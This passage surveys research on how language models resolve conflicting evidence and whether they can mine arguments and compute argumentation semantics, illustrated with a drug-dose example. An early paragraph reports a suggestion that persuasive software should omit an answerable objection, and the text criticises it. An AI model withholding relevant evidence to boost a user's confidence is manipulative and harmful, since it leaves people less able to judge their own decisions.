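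CF2 was the best predictor in the Luxembourg study, and related experiments summarised in *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* also favoured CF2 and stage semantics. But both semantics can accept contradictory conclusions, as in the harder tandem cases, and that is unacceptable for doses even if students agree with the results. None of these experiments tested whether following a semantics leads people to true conclusions, which would be much better evidence than agreement.

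Persuasion and good reasoning can require opposite behaviour. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that software meant to persuade people may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer, because people's confidence doesn't fully recover after the answer. An assistant that followed this advice would never mention the newsletter to the patient. The patient would have more confidence in the notice, but no answer ready if they came across the newsletter's report elsewhere.

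## What models do when their inputs conflict

The experiments on reinstatement gave each participant only a handful of arguments. Researchers can give a language model thousands of conflicting texts and change one detail at a time, such as the order of the documents or the name of a publisher. The formal theories predict which of these changes should alter the answer.

### Memory against a supplied document

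Early studies seemed to disagree about how often models keep a memorised answer when the context contradicts it. In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time. A year later Hung-Ting Chen and colleagues supplied 50 to 100 passages per question, and the share of memorised answers fell below 3.6%. In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent false passages instead of swapped names, and models adopted the false answer about 96% of the time.

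Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies measured different situations. If the model sees only a document, whether it follows the document depends on how coherent the document is. A passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original name, while a fluent false passage has no such mismatch. If the model has already stated its own answer, the outcome depends on how well it knows the fact. If the instructions say which source to use, they matter more than the document's coherence or the model's knowledge.

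The test used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and similar works, each paired with one sentence stating a wrong answer. The last column comes from a run with only 100 questions.

| Wrong answer adopted (%) | Sentence alone | After the model has answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
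| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The middle column averages over famous and obscure subjects. GPT-5.5 gave way on 94.6% of the obscure ones and 71.0% of the famous ones, and every model except Gemini showed a similar gap.

The first column looks like AGM's success postulate, under which a reasoner believes whatever arrives. The second looks more like screened revision, where well-established beliefs can withstand new information. But in belief revision, the standing of a belief doesn't depend on whether the reasoner has just stated it, and in these results it did. The model had to have given the answer in an earlier turn, since telling GPT-5.5 "you said" followed by its own answer, all in one message, had almost no effect (98.2%). The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up message also said that a new source disagreed, which may have made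 the models more careful.

The third column shows the effect of telling the models to use only the document. All five then adopted the wrong answer essentially every time. One could read this instruction as the user ranking the sources, which ASPIC+ would allow, but a user can supply a bad ranking without noticing. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested a prompt that asks the model to check whether a passage is reliable and then either answer from it or abstain. Compared with a prompt that let the models use both sources, it raised adoption of planted false answers from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini, on news events from before their training cutoffs. When the passage was true, the reliability-check prompt lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

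The harm seems to come from giving the passage priority, not from the checking. On 902 more recent questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without a check increased the adoption of false answers, and adding the check reduced it. A different prompt, which warned about misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge, recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost with the checking prompt. It changed accuracy on true passages by less than a point. None of these prompts helps much with events the model has no information about. On those, GPT-5.1 adopted over 90% of the planted answers whether or not the prompt asked for a check.

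### Which memories hold out

Fouilhé and colleagues tested what makes a model keep its memorised answer when the prompt flatly contradicts it, for example by claiming that London is the capital of Poland. Across 31 models, larger ones kept their memorised answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.53 with size). Seventeen of the models kept their answers more often when the country was frequently mentioned, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Training after the initial text-prediction stage had no consistent effect. It made the Qwen3 models more likely to follow the prompt and one version of the Ministral models much less likely to.

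The results so far are compatible with a ranking of beliefs by how well established they are, but others are not. Rephrasing only the question, for instance by opening with "Of course", could shift Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract puts the largest such swing at 80. A paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false claim and the question, raised the rate at which one Pythia model adopted the false capital from 29% to 93%. The same paragraph lowered that rate in some Qwen3 and Ministral models, by as much as 28 and 39 points respectively. These models therefore lack non-interference, the property that keeps unrelated material from affecting an answer.

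How easily supplied text changes a model's answer also depends on how often the fact changes. Augenstein reports that on DynamicQA, a dataset that sorts facts by how often they change, supplied text easily shifted models' answers about facts that never change and had less effect on facts that change regularly. Models should instead be readier to update facts that change, such as the world champion. Changeability was the most consistent predictor of resistance, ahead of the fact's popularity, though the correlation that Jeripity Venkata quotes from that work is a modest −0.27. The measure may partly explain the result, because it records how far a model's answers move, and a model whose answers are already spread across several champions may have less room to move.

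Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a proxy for changeability. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the count covers every edit to the entry, not just edits to the fact in question, and a film's director doesn't change anyway.

Models also fail in the opposite way, by giving up a current answer for an old document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tests this with dated official sources and 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It presents the same document twice, once with an evaluation date on which it was still valid and once with a date after something had replaced it. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, so a model that used the dates properly would follow the document only when it was still valid. Models were nearly perfect on settled matters and substantially worse on recent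 ones. An outdated document could overturn an answer that the same model got right without any document. An assistant that knows the 2024 limit and retrieves the 2019 leaflet could make the same mistake.

Such conflicts may be rare in ordinary use. Augenstein's group compared artificial conflicts with evidence actually retrieved for claims, and found that the retrieved evidence rarely contained conflicts and that models rarely rejected it. The percentages above only measure how models respond to artificial conflicts.

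### Where the conflict appears inside the network

A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the output. Researchers can use a technique called the logit lens to apply the output step to an earlier layer and see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to show that the memorised answer and the supplied one separate decisively only in the second half of the network. Similarly, the work on stale documents found that support for the up-to-date answer barely changes in early layers and drops sharply near the output.

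Conflicts between memorized facts also show up in a model's later layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* describes four small models trained on biographies of invented people, some of whom had two different universities or employers. Each model had a control trained on the same people without the contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, confidence rose similarly in both versions until the last eight layers, where the control converged on an answer and the conflicted model became less certain again.

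Copying the activity of one attention layer from the twin into the conflicted model changed the answer in up to 66.5% of the invented cases, but in at most 42.5% of cases built from real-world facts. The study found no single circuit that handles conflicts in general. It seems more likely that separate circuits store the competing facts and that the stronger one determines the answer. If so, there may be no internal procedure to compare with a formal rule, at least in models of this size.

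### ContextConflict

When documents conflict with each other, the model's memory matters less and the theories are more relevant. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues released ContextConflict, a large test of such conflicts with 5,781 samples from ten existing collections. GPT-5 wrote some of the conflicting evidence or added dates in about 30% of the samples, but the correct answers came from the original collections or from human annotators. Three of the six conflict types have a correct answer, and six of the seven models they tested scored as follows.

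| Accuracy (%) | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.7 |

One temporal question asks which university a researcher attended in 2030. The first passage places the researcher at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. The second, dated December 2038, celebrates 14 years at Macquarie University. The correct answer is Macquarie, because subtracting 14 years from 2038 gives a start date of 2024. Once both passages have dates, neither attacks the other, so the question tests whether a model notices that the conflict is only apparent.

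One of the inferential questions is whether the choral conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. Some of the evidence suggests enthusiasm, but some suggests that a scholar may study chant for historical or religious reasons. The correct answer is "uncertain", which the prompt reserves for conflicting lines of reasoning. Grounded semantics treats two arguments that attack each other in almost exactly the same way. The low scores don't establish that models fail to reason this way, because the same column includes medical cases with one right diagnosis.

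In a misinformation question about lung disease in mice, one sentence reports a real finding and two others, written by GPT-5, contradict it. Nothing in the text gives a reason to prefer any of the three. Dung's theory would produce two preferred extensions without a way to choose between them, and a model that counted sentences would answer incorrectly. Only knowledge of lung research can show which claim is true, so a model that fails here hasn't broken any rule of argumentation.

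The other three types call for balanced summaries, and for these the paper measured how much each document influenced the summary. A small separate model estimates how probable the summary is given each possible selection of the documents. A document's share of the influence is its average contribution to that probability, known as its Shapley value. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first document had 69.0% of the influence in ambiguity cases, where several people or things share a name. Those cases have about three documents each, so an equal share would be roughly 34%. The first document also had the largest share in the other two types, at 38.4% and 35.0%. All seven models gave more weight to earlier evidence.

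After Yang and colleagues shuffled the documents, the first document still had 59.0% in ambiguity cases. If "first" refers to the shuffled order, position itself matters a good deal, though the drop suggests that some of the original lead came from what the first documents said.

#### Registering a conflict and handling it

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models detect conflicts internally. They paired each conflicting set of documents with a consistent version and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two using the model's internal activity. They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it rates a random conflicting case above a random consistent one, so guessing would score 0.5. For most conflict types, the AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle and later layers. Llama 3.1 8B therefore carries a clear signal of temporal conflicts but still answers fewer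 than one in five of them correctly.

The consistent versions mostly came from deleting documents, so a probe might simply detect that the prompt is shorter. That explanation is less likely because the probe did little better than chance on news articles from AllSides, even though those pairs also differed by deletion. These articles disagree through emphasis and choice of facts without contradicting each other outright, so the signal probably does track contradiction, but mainly contradiction that is visible on the surface.

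If the model registers the conflict and then leans on the first document, pushing its internal activity away from that document might help. The steering method works like this:

1. Run the model on each document alone and average the resulting activity, layer by layer. Call this the neutral centre.
2. Run it on all the documents together. The result sits closer to the first document's activity than the neutral centre does.
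3. Average the difference between the two over a fifth of the data to get one fixed direction per layer.
4. Add that direction to the activity at every step while the model writes its answer.

This raised Llama 3.1 8B's temporal accuracy by 19.2 points, to 38.7%, and improved the two other scores. gpt-oss-20b, which started at 63.2%, gained less than a point on temporal conflicts.

The neutral centre is closer to belief merging than to argumentation, since it gives every document the same weight even when other documents contradict it. Equal weighting isn't a good final policy for evidence with dates, but it probably helps because a model that barely uses the second document can't compare its date with the first one's.

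### Newer models

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and the Llama models are older. Much stronger models have since replaced them, but the results on later models come from narrower tests. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) pairs a piece of evidence for a hypothesis with a constructed piece of equal strength against it. For a Bayesian, the shift in log odds from both together is the sum of the two separate shifts. GPT-5.6 Sol came very close to that sum, missing it by 0.26 decibans on average, an error of about 6% in the odds. Claude Opus 5 missed it by 1.55 decibans on average, an error of about 43%.

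That is a large improvement on the small text predictors that moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. It is also an easier problem than the drug-limit example, because its two pieces of evidence bear directly on the same hypothesis and neither is about whether the other can be trusted.

### Conflicts that take several steps to notice

A patient's assistant will connect the newsletter with the dose only if it works out that withdrawing the notice changes the limit. Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) built 1,080 pairs of texts in *MAGIC* to test for this kind of indirect conflict. They took small networks of facts from Wikidata, had a model alter them to contradict the originals, and turned both versions into prose. In one example, the original text places the town of Novo Jardim in the Brazilian state of Tocantins. The altered text says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that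 Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. The two texts conflict because the town can't be in both states, even though no sentence directly denies another.

The five models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, detected conflicts in 64.5% of the pairs on average and located all of them correctly in 40.5%. Indirect conflicts were harder to detect and to locate. When a pair contained several conflicts, the models more easily noticed that something was wrong but had more trouble finding every conflict.

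The detection score is generous, because one success in three attempts counted as detection. A model that reports conflicts everywhere would also score well, because every pair contained one. That may be part of why GPT-4o-mini (83.6%) beat the reasoning model o1 (68.1%), which tended to answer "no conflict" in doubtful cases. The location score is more useful, and o1 scored 49.7% on it. A system that relied on a model like this to draw the attack graph would have left out many attacks.

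### Order

Swapping the order of the two texts in MAGIC hardly affected detection, except in the weakest of the four models compared. But studies of how models choose between conflicting texts disagree even about the direction of the order effect. Yang and colleagues found a bias towards earlier evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also reports that models are less likely to abandon a belief when the evidence confirming it comes first. Yet the models in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) generally did better at following the most recent source when it came later in the prompt. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect varied with the model and the type of conflict, and was smaller in models trained to reason before answering.

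*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) suggests why the results vary so much. The position effect in Google's Gemma 4 changed by at least a factor of five depending on the wording of the headers and how much text the two documents shared word for word, even though the underlying disagreement stayed the same. Position bias may therefore depend on the layout as well as the model, so it can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

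Any order effect is inconsistent with both Dung's theory and belief merging. An order effect that changes direction with the layout is also inconsistent with lexicographic revision, which always favours the newest information.

### Copies

Schuster and colleagues separated two things that usually go together, agreement among sources and repetition of text. They put a claim from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, in three arrangements:

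- Two different users each posted the same table of facts.
- The same two users appeared as joint sources of a single table.
- One user's table appeared twice.

The 13 models' preferences shifted mainly when the text was repeated, and the number of people vouching for it had little effect. The first arrangement shifted preferences by 33.9 points on average, the second by 6.2, and the third by 30.0. If the number of people vouching had determined the shift, the first two arrangements would have had the same effect and the third would have had none.

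None of the formal theories describes this behavior. The models nearly reversed the Bayesian treatment of repetition, since they counted a copy as further evidence and gave little weight to a second independent source. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found, however, that models make some distinction between the two. When the models started with one document on each side, additional paraphrases lost their effect faster than additional distinct documents did.

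Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence them helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Training worked better, showing that a model can learn to be less sensitive to repetition even if ordinary training doesn't teach it. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference between sources. It also carried over to kinds of source not in the training data.

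### Sources, dates and style

Models come closest to a formal theory in how they rank sources. In Schuster and colleagues' tests, every model's preferences among the four types of source were strictly transitive, so no model preferred a newspaper to a person, a person to an agency, and the agency to the newspaper. An argumentation system needs a ranking without cycles to produce a single answer. Within a type, the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, though popularity is a more doubtful guide.

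Designers can't rely on a model to report this ranking accurately. When the researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. Systems like those of Freedman and colleagues or Han and colleagues depend on explicit scores for arguments or sources, and a score obtained by asking a model may not match the one it acts on.

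Models seem to give more weight to dates than to stated reliability. Those in *When Text and Numbers Disagree* followed a cue about which source was newer quite consistently, but did noticeably worse with a cue about which was more reliable. This tendency would correctly favour the 2024 notice over the 2019 leaflet, but would do little to stop a model from trusting a newer newsletter over the register.

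Presentation also strongly influences how models answer. In Gemma 4, the way a header framed a source moved the answer by 1.05 nats, while reading position moved it by 0.27. (On this logarithmic scale, 0.69 is a doubling.) Augenstein's group found that models make more use of fact-checking articles, probably because these are assertive and to the point, but that references to outside sources made little difference. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent, coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, and all 31 models they tested became more likely to accept the false claim. A formal system would not treat any of these features as arguments unless somebody wrote a rule linking style to reliability.

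Most of the models also picked a side when they had no basis for choosing. Schuster and colleagues gave them conflicts between two equally plausible claims with no sources attached, and included "can't be answered" as an option. Only one of the 13 models gave that option more than half the probability on average, and several gave it less than 2%. Grounded semantics would leave both claims undecided every time. The models act more like Horty's reasoner who picks one extension and answers from it, without checking that the extension can defend itself.

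### Defence against attackers

None of these experiments tests whether a model accepts a claim only if it is defended. A direct test could copy the design that Rahwan and colleagues used with people. The experimenter would ask the model for the dose given the leaflet and the notice, again after adding the newsletter, and again after adding the register, to see whether the model returns to accepting the notice. Exercises with explicit attack graphs test the formal skill, but not whether a model uses it on ordinary documents.

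Jeripity Venkata's experiment provides some indirect evidence. Its instruction to rely on the model's own knowledge came with a warning that the document might contain errors. In ASPIC+ terms, the warning undercuts the document, so the memorised answer should be reinstated, and GPT-5.5 and Claude mostly gave that answer. But the same prompt also told the models outright not to use the document, and following that instruction would explain the result just as well.

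In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) took questions that a model answers correctly on its own and supplied a context with a wrong answer. The model was free to use its own knowledge, so it had a good counterargument available, but Qwen3.5-35B answered correctly only 8.2% of the time. They then had the model write down what it knew before answering, as short notes that confirmed, contradicted or added to particular facts in the context. With these notes in the prompt, each marked with an estimate of its reliability, accuracy rose to 67.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 12.0% to 32.2%.

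The model had the counterargument but didn't use it until something made it explicit. In Dung's terms, its argument graph was missing an attack, so it could accept a claim that it was able to refute.

### From behaviour to a norm

Each of the formal theories is wrong somewhere as a description of what models do. Order effects and the influence of plant cells show that the models as a whole don't compute a Dung semantics over the documents they receive. They might still apply one to an inaccurate graph, in which attacks appear and disappear when the layout of the input changes. Final answers alone don't show whether a model misreads the conflict or reads it correctly and then resolves it badly. The probes help a little, since they suggest that models do register surface contradictions.

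Like the experiments on people, these results don't show whether models *should* follow one of the theories. For instance, the models presumably learned their preference for government sources from text written by people who share it. Finding out whether that preference is good requires checking the sources' claims against the facts.

Pham and Tran turn this into a small theorem. Suppose a system scores +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and let π be the share of contexts whose answer is right. A rule that ignores π has the expected score

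S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

where S(1) is its score on right contexts and S(0) its score on wrong ones. This is a straight line in π. Someone who knew π could choose the best rule for each value of it, so their score is the highest of all the lines at every point. No single line can match it everywhere, unless one rule happens to be best for every π.

Scores for methods that follow the context depend heavily on whether the context is right. With Qwen3.5-35B, these methods scored between 64 and 72 points out of 100 on right contexts and between −57 and −74 on wrong ones. A method with scores of 70 and −65 would break even when 48% of contexts are right, and below that it would do better never to answer.

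Pham and Tran show that the size of the disagreement between the context and the model's memory can't help a system decide which to trust, because it is the same whichever of the two is wrong. One method, AdaCAD, leans towards the context in proportion to this disagreement. On wrong contexts, its average weight was 0.375 when the model knew the right answer and 0.367 when it didn't. When the context was wrong and the model knew the right answer, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

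An argumentation system with a ranking fixed in advance is also a straight line in this sense. It would be excellent where the ranking suits the documents and confidently wrong elsewhere. This limits what anyone can learn about the right ranking by watching models, though it isn't an objection to the semantics, which leaves the ranking open. For the patient's assistant, we would need to know how often a trade newsletter is right when it reports a withdrawal, which we could estimate by checking a few hundred such reports against what the regulator actually did.

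## Whether models can extract arguments and apply the semantics

Models don't follow Dung's semantics when they answer from ordinary documents, but a designer could still ask them to. The system would have to turn the documents into a graph of arguments and attacks, which researchers call argument mining, and then work out which arguments to accept. A short program can compute the grounded extension without error once it has the graph, but there is no such program for building the graph from the documents.

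### Finding arguments and attacks in text

An argument mining system usually marks the passages that belong to an argument, then labels them as claims or premises, then decides which ones support or attack others. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks on these and other argumentation skills, and tests 11 models on them. On the mining tasks, GPT-4.1 had an average F1 score of 0.536 with instructions alone and 0.597 with four worked examples in the prompt. The best open model, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.527 with examples.

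These averages probably understate how well the models find attacks, because they include tasks in which the model must mark exactly where a passage starts and ends, and a difference of one word counts as a miss. On one such task, with text from web discussions, GPT-4.1 scored 0.212, and even the best model trained on that task reached only 0.270. The patient's assistant doesn't need that precision, because the dose doesn't depend on whether the newsletter's argument begins before or after the words "In other news".

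Models do better when they only have to classify a relation. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 correctly judged whether a text argued for or against a thesis in 91.9% of cases from debate websites. It was right 78.0% of the time on a second collection, where the text could also contain no argument. Asking the question in several wordings and combining the answers by vote typically improved results by a few points. The models had trouble with implied criticism, and their answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

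Building an attack graph also requires the harder judgement of how two arguments relate. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) had experts in EU politics label 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither. Two experts labelled each pair, agreeing 76.6% of the time, and a third settled the disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final label in 74% of pairs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68%. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that disagreement between experts may limit how well any model can score. But if the third expert always sided with one of the first two, an average expert matched the final label in about 88% of pairs, which would leave Sonnet room to improve.

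Recent models can also do badly on tasks that sound simpler. *Swiss4Arg* (Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues, 2026) uses the official brochures for 53 Swiss federal votes, which present the arguments on both sides in four languages. Students labelled each segment as a claim, a premise or neither. On this task, GPT-5.4 scored 0.556 from instructions alone, while a much smaller model trained on the brochures scored 0.859. GPT-5.4 often mistook premises for claims, and the students also disagreed about this distinction. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between students was 0.548 for these labels and 0.623 for which segment supports or attacks which. Dung's theory needs only the attacks, so confusing premises with claims does limited harm there.

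Cunningham and colleagues found instead that large reasoning models beat small trained ones on new data. The two results would be consistent if training mainly teaches a model the conventions of one dataset, because Conrad and colleagues trained and tested their small model on the same series of brochures. An assistant that reads leaflets, registers and newsletters works with text that is closer to new data.

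Models can also report false attacks. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) reports that a model asked to identify the relations between arguments in a debate tended to rely on surface wording. Of the attacks it reported, 17.75% had a speaker attacking their own arguments, which people seldom do in a debate. Using the probabilities the model assigned to each label, instead of only its stated answer, cut this share to 7.17%.

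Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false conflicts because, as *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) notes, most pairs of arguments are unrelated. In the paper's own test, however, only about 40% of pairs are unrelated. Twenty documents form 190 pairs. If ten pairs conflict and the model wrongly reports a conflict in 5% of the other 180, the graph will contain nine false conflicts and at most ten real ones.

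### Rebuilding the whole graph

The newsletter in the drug-limit example affects the dose only through a premise that it leaves unstated. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built a pipeline that tries to recover such premises. Its main steps are:

1. Find the components of the argument and pick out the main conclusion.
2. Ask the model which components support or attack the conclusion, then ask the same about each of those, and so on outwards.
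3. For each link, ask which unstated premises it depends on, and add them.
4. For each attack, ask whether it is an undercut.

On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the pipeline identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and the links between components 80.6% of the time. The 80.6% excludes arguments where the pipeline and the textbook shared fewer than two components. Two raters gave the added premises an average of 2.86 out of 3. They rated the undercuts just as highly, but only eight arguments contained any.

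The same system did far worse on two standard collections. Its F1 score for relations was 0.193 on abstracts of clinical trials and 0.003 on student essays. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct components, these scores rose to 0.462 and 0.227, which means that much of the failure came from the requirement to match passages exactly. A specialised system from 2022 had scored 0.387 on the abstracts and 0.552 on the essays. Pirozelli and colleagues' system beat it on the abstracts only when given the correct components, which the older system had to find for itself.

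The textbook result is more relevant to an assistant, which can mark passages loosely as long as it gets the relations right. But the graphs varied considerably between runs on the same text. Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several graphs and choosing the most coherent one. This may not help with the four drug documents, because the leaflet and the newsletter also form a coherent story.

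The full pipeline doesn't allow cycles, which is a bigger difficulty for conflicting documents. This restriction is reasonable for one author's argument, where a conclusion shouldn't support its own premise, but the leaflet and the notice attack each other. The pipeline would keep only the attack on whichever of them it had chosen as the main conclusion, so in this example it would always reject the claim it started from. If it starts from "the limit is 40 mg", only the notice's attack on the leaflet remains and the grounded extension gives 20 mg, while starting from "the limit is 20 mg" gives 40 mg.

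Cunningham and colleagues use a different rule for the debates themselves, under which a speech may attack only earlier speeches. That makes sense in a parliament, because nobody can reply to a speech before hearing it. With retrieved documents, this rule would leave the last one without an attacker, so the system would always accept it, even if it was unreliable. This is the success postulate again, with the same weakness.

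### How one wrong attack changes the dose

In the ranked version of the drug-limit graph, the notice (b) attacks the leaflet (a), the newsletter (c) attacks the notice, and the register (d) attacks the newsletter. The answer is 20 mg. The table shows the result if the system misses or reverses one of these attacks and gets everything else right.

| Mistake | Grounded extension | Limit |
|---|---|---|
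| None | {b, d} | 20 mg |
| Misses register → newsletter | {a, c, d} | 40 mg |
| Reverses register → newsletter | {a, c} | 40 mg |
| Misses newsletter → notice | {b, d} | 20 mg |
| Reverses newsletter → notice | {b, d} | 20 mg |
| Misses notice → leaflet | {a, b, d} | 20 mg and 40 mg |
| Reverses notice → leaflet | {a, d} | 40 mg |

Four of the six mistakes change the answer. The other two, about the newsletter's attack on the notice, are harmless only because the register defeats the newsletter. If the retriever hadn't found the register, a system that missed this attack would answer 20 mg based on a notice that, as far as the documents show, had been withdrawn.

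A check for contradictory conclusions would catch the two harmful omissions, because one extension contains both doses and another contains both the withdrawal and the register's statement that the notice is in force. It would miss the two harmful reversals, which produce consistent sets that look correct.

Suppose a model gets each of the three attacks right 80% of the time, independently, and adds no false ones. It reaches the correct dose if it gets the notice's attack right, unless it also gets the newsletter's right and the register's wrong. The probability of a correct dose is therefore 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.8), or about 67%. At 95% per attack, it would be about 90%. Accuracy would usually be lower for longer chains, since they give the model more chances to make a mistake.

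### Checking a graph before using it

Developers often have a second language model review the argument graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested this on 112 human-annotated graphs. They planted defects such as a missing field, a duplicated identifier, a link to something that doesn't exist, or a circle of claims supporting one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the reviewer, caught 96% to 100% of each kind in at least one of three runs.

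The model did less well on correct graphs, objecting to 11 of the 112 and changing its verdict on 6.2% of them between runs on identical input. An ordinary program makes neither mistake on these defects. The program also took about a millisecond per graph, against 2.8 seconds for the model.

The reviewer objected to 13.8% of the graphs containing exceptions, which are premises that block an argument, and to 5.6% of the others. In some cases it had misread an exception as a premise that supports the argument. The newsletter's report is an exception when it undercuts the notice.

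None of the planted defects was a reversed attack. A graph in which the newsletter defeats the register has all its fields, no duplicates and no broken links, so the program would pass it. Catching the mistake requires going back to the documents and knowing something about registers and newsletters. Bąba and Chudziak propose that a program check the graph's form first, then a solver compute the semantics, then a model compare the graph with the text, and finally a person review it. The solver would flag any graph whose main claim ends up defeated or undecided. They haven't tested the solver's check, and it would help little with the patient's question, where the claim for one of the two doses has to be defeated.

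### Computing the extensions

Li and colleagues tested models on random graphs of up to 25 numbered arguments, with no argument text. They gave the models each graph in a standard file format, and used 60,000 graphs for training and 2,000 for testing. They counted an answer as correct only if the set of accepted arguments was exactly right. GPT-4o found the grounded extension in 54% of cases. The small Qwen2.5-7B found it in 31% before training and 97% after.

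The two models' scores without training on the task are outdated, since much stronger models have replaced them. The lasting result is that a model with 7 billion parameters can learn the labelling procedure almost perfectly from examples.

Complete extensions are harder because there can be several. Li and colleagues gave the models the grounded extension and asked for the other complete extensions. After training, all the sets Qwen proposed were conflict-free, up from 71%, and it found every complete extension in 91% of cases, up from 43%. A conflict-free set can still be wrong, and Li and colleagues describe one such error, in which the set can't defend all its members.

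The training examples explained each step, such as "6 attacks 2 and 6 is IN, so 2 is OUT". These explanations made little difference on graphs of the sizes used in training. On larger graphs, with 26 to 35 arguments, Qwen found the grounded extension 85% of the time when trained with the explanations, 72% when trained with the result of each step but not the reason, and 68% when trained with only final answers. The reasons seem to have helped the model learn the procedure, not just typical answers.

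The mistakes Li and colleagues catalogue are mostly bookkeeping errors. Models cited attacks that weren't in the graph, lost track of a label they had already assigned, or stopped too soon. In the ranked drug-limit graph, a model that stopped after labelling the register IN and the newsletter OUT would leave the notice undecided. The patient would get no dose, and the unfinished calculation would look like proper caution.

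### Premises, rules and preferences

The graphs in that test had no content. ArgGYM, by Deveci and colleagues, has 1,440 problems of 12 types in ASPIC+, where the model also has to handle premises, rules and preferences. In six types, the model has to analyse or formalise, for example by working out which claims stand or why an argument fails. In the other six, it has to change the theory, for instance by adding something that defeats a given claim. A program then recomputes the result, so any change that works counts as correct.

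Of the 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4% at its highest reasoning effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came second with 62.9%, and several small models solved almost nothing. Deveci and colleagues didn't test Claude or OpenAI's closed models, so the best current models may do better.

Models often got most of an answer right but not all of it. When asked for the status of several claims, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit but got every status right in only 35.8% of problems. Badly formatted answers explain almost none of this gap. Errors were associated with long chains of reasoning and with claims whose correct status was undecided. The second pattern is worrying because conflicting documents often leave claims undecided.

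All 17 models that solved any problems did worse under weakest-link, which judges an argument by its weakest part, than under last-link. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.9% under last-link to 71.8% under weakest-link. The two orderings had different problems, which might explain part of the gap. Deveci and colleagues checked this with one model, Qwen3.5-4B, on one task. Its score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% when they asked for the last-link answers to 60 weakest-link problems. The opposite switch on 60 other problems lowered its score from 23.3% to 20.0%, which could be due to chance.

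Models generally find weakest-link harder than last-link, which is inconvenient because weakest-link seems the better choice for reasoning about facts. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash diagnosed why arguments failed in 73.3% of weakest-link problems and only 28.3% of last-link ones.

### Training and Belief-R

Deveci and colleagues also used their checking program to train Qwen3.5-4B on freshly generated problems, rewarding the model when the program accepted its answer. Its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%, and it also improved on levels beyond any it had trained on.

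Most of the gain was in changing theories, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analysis and formalisation tasks, it rose from 16.4% to 26.6%. The patient's assistant mainly needs analysis, because it has to determine which claims the documents leave undefeated and doesn't need to invent a new argument that defeats the register.

The training hardly carried over to Belief-R, a set of ordinary-language questions that test whether a model revises a conclusion when new evidence warrants it. The score was 49.9 before training and 49.6 after. It averages results on questions where the model should change its conclusion and questions where it shouldn't, so a model that never changes anything gets about 50. Deveci and colleagues confirm that the model almost never revised a conclusion when it should have, before or after training.

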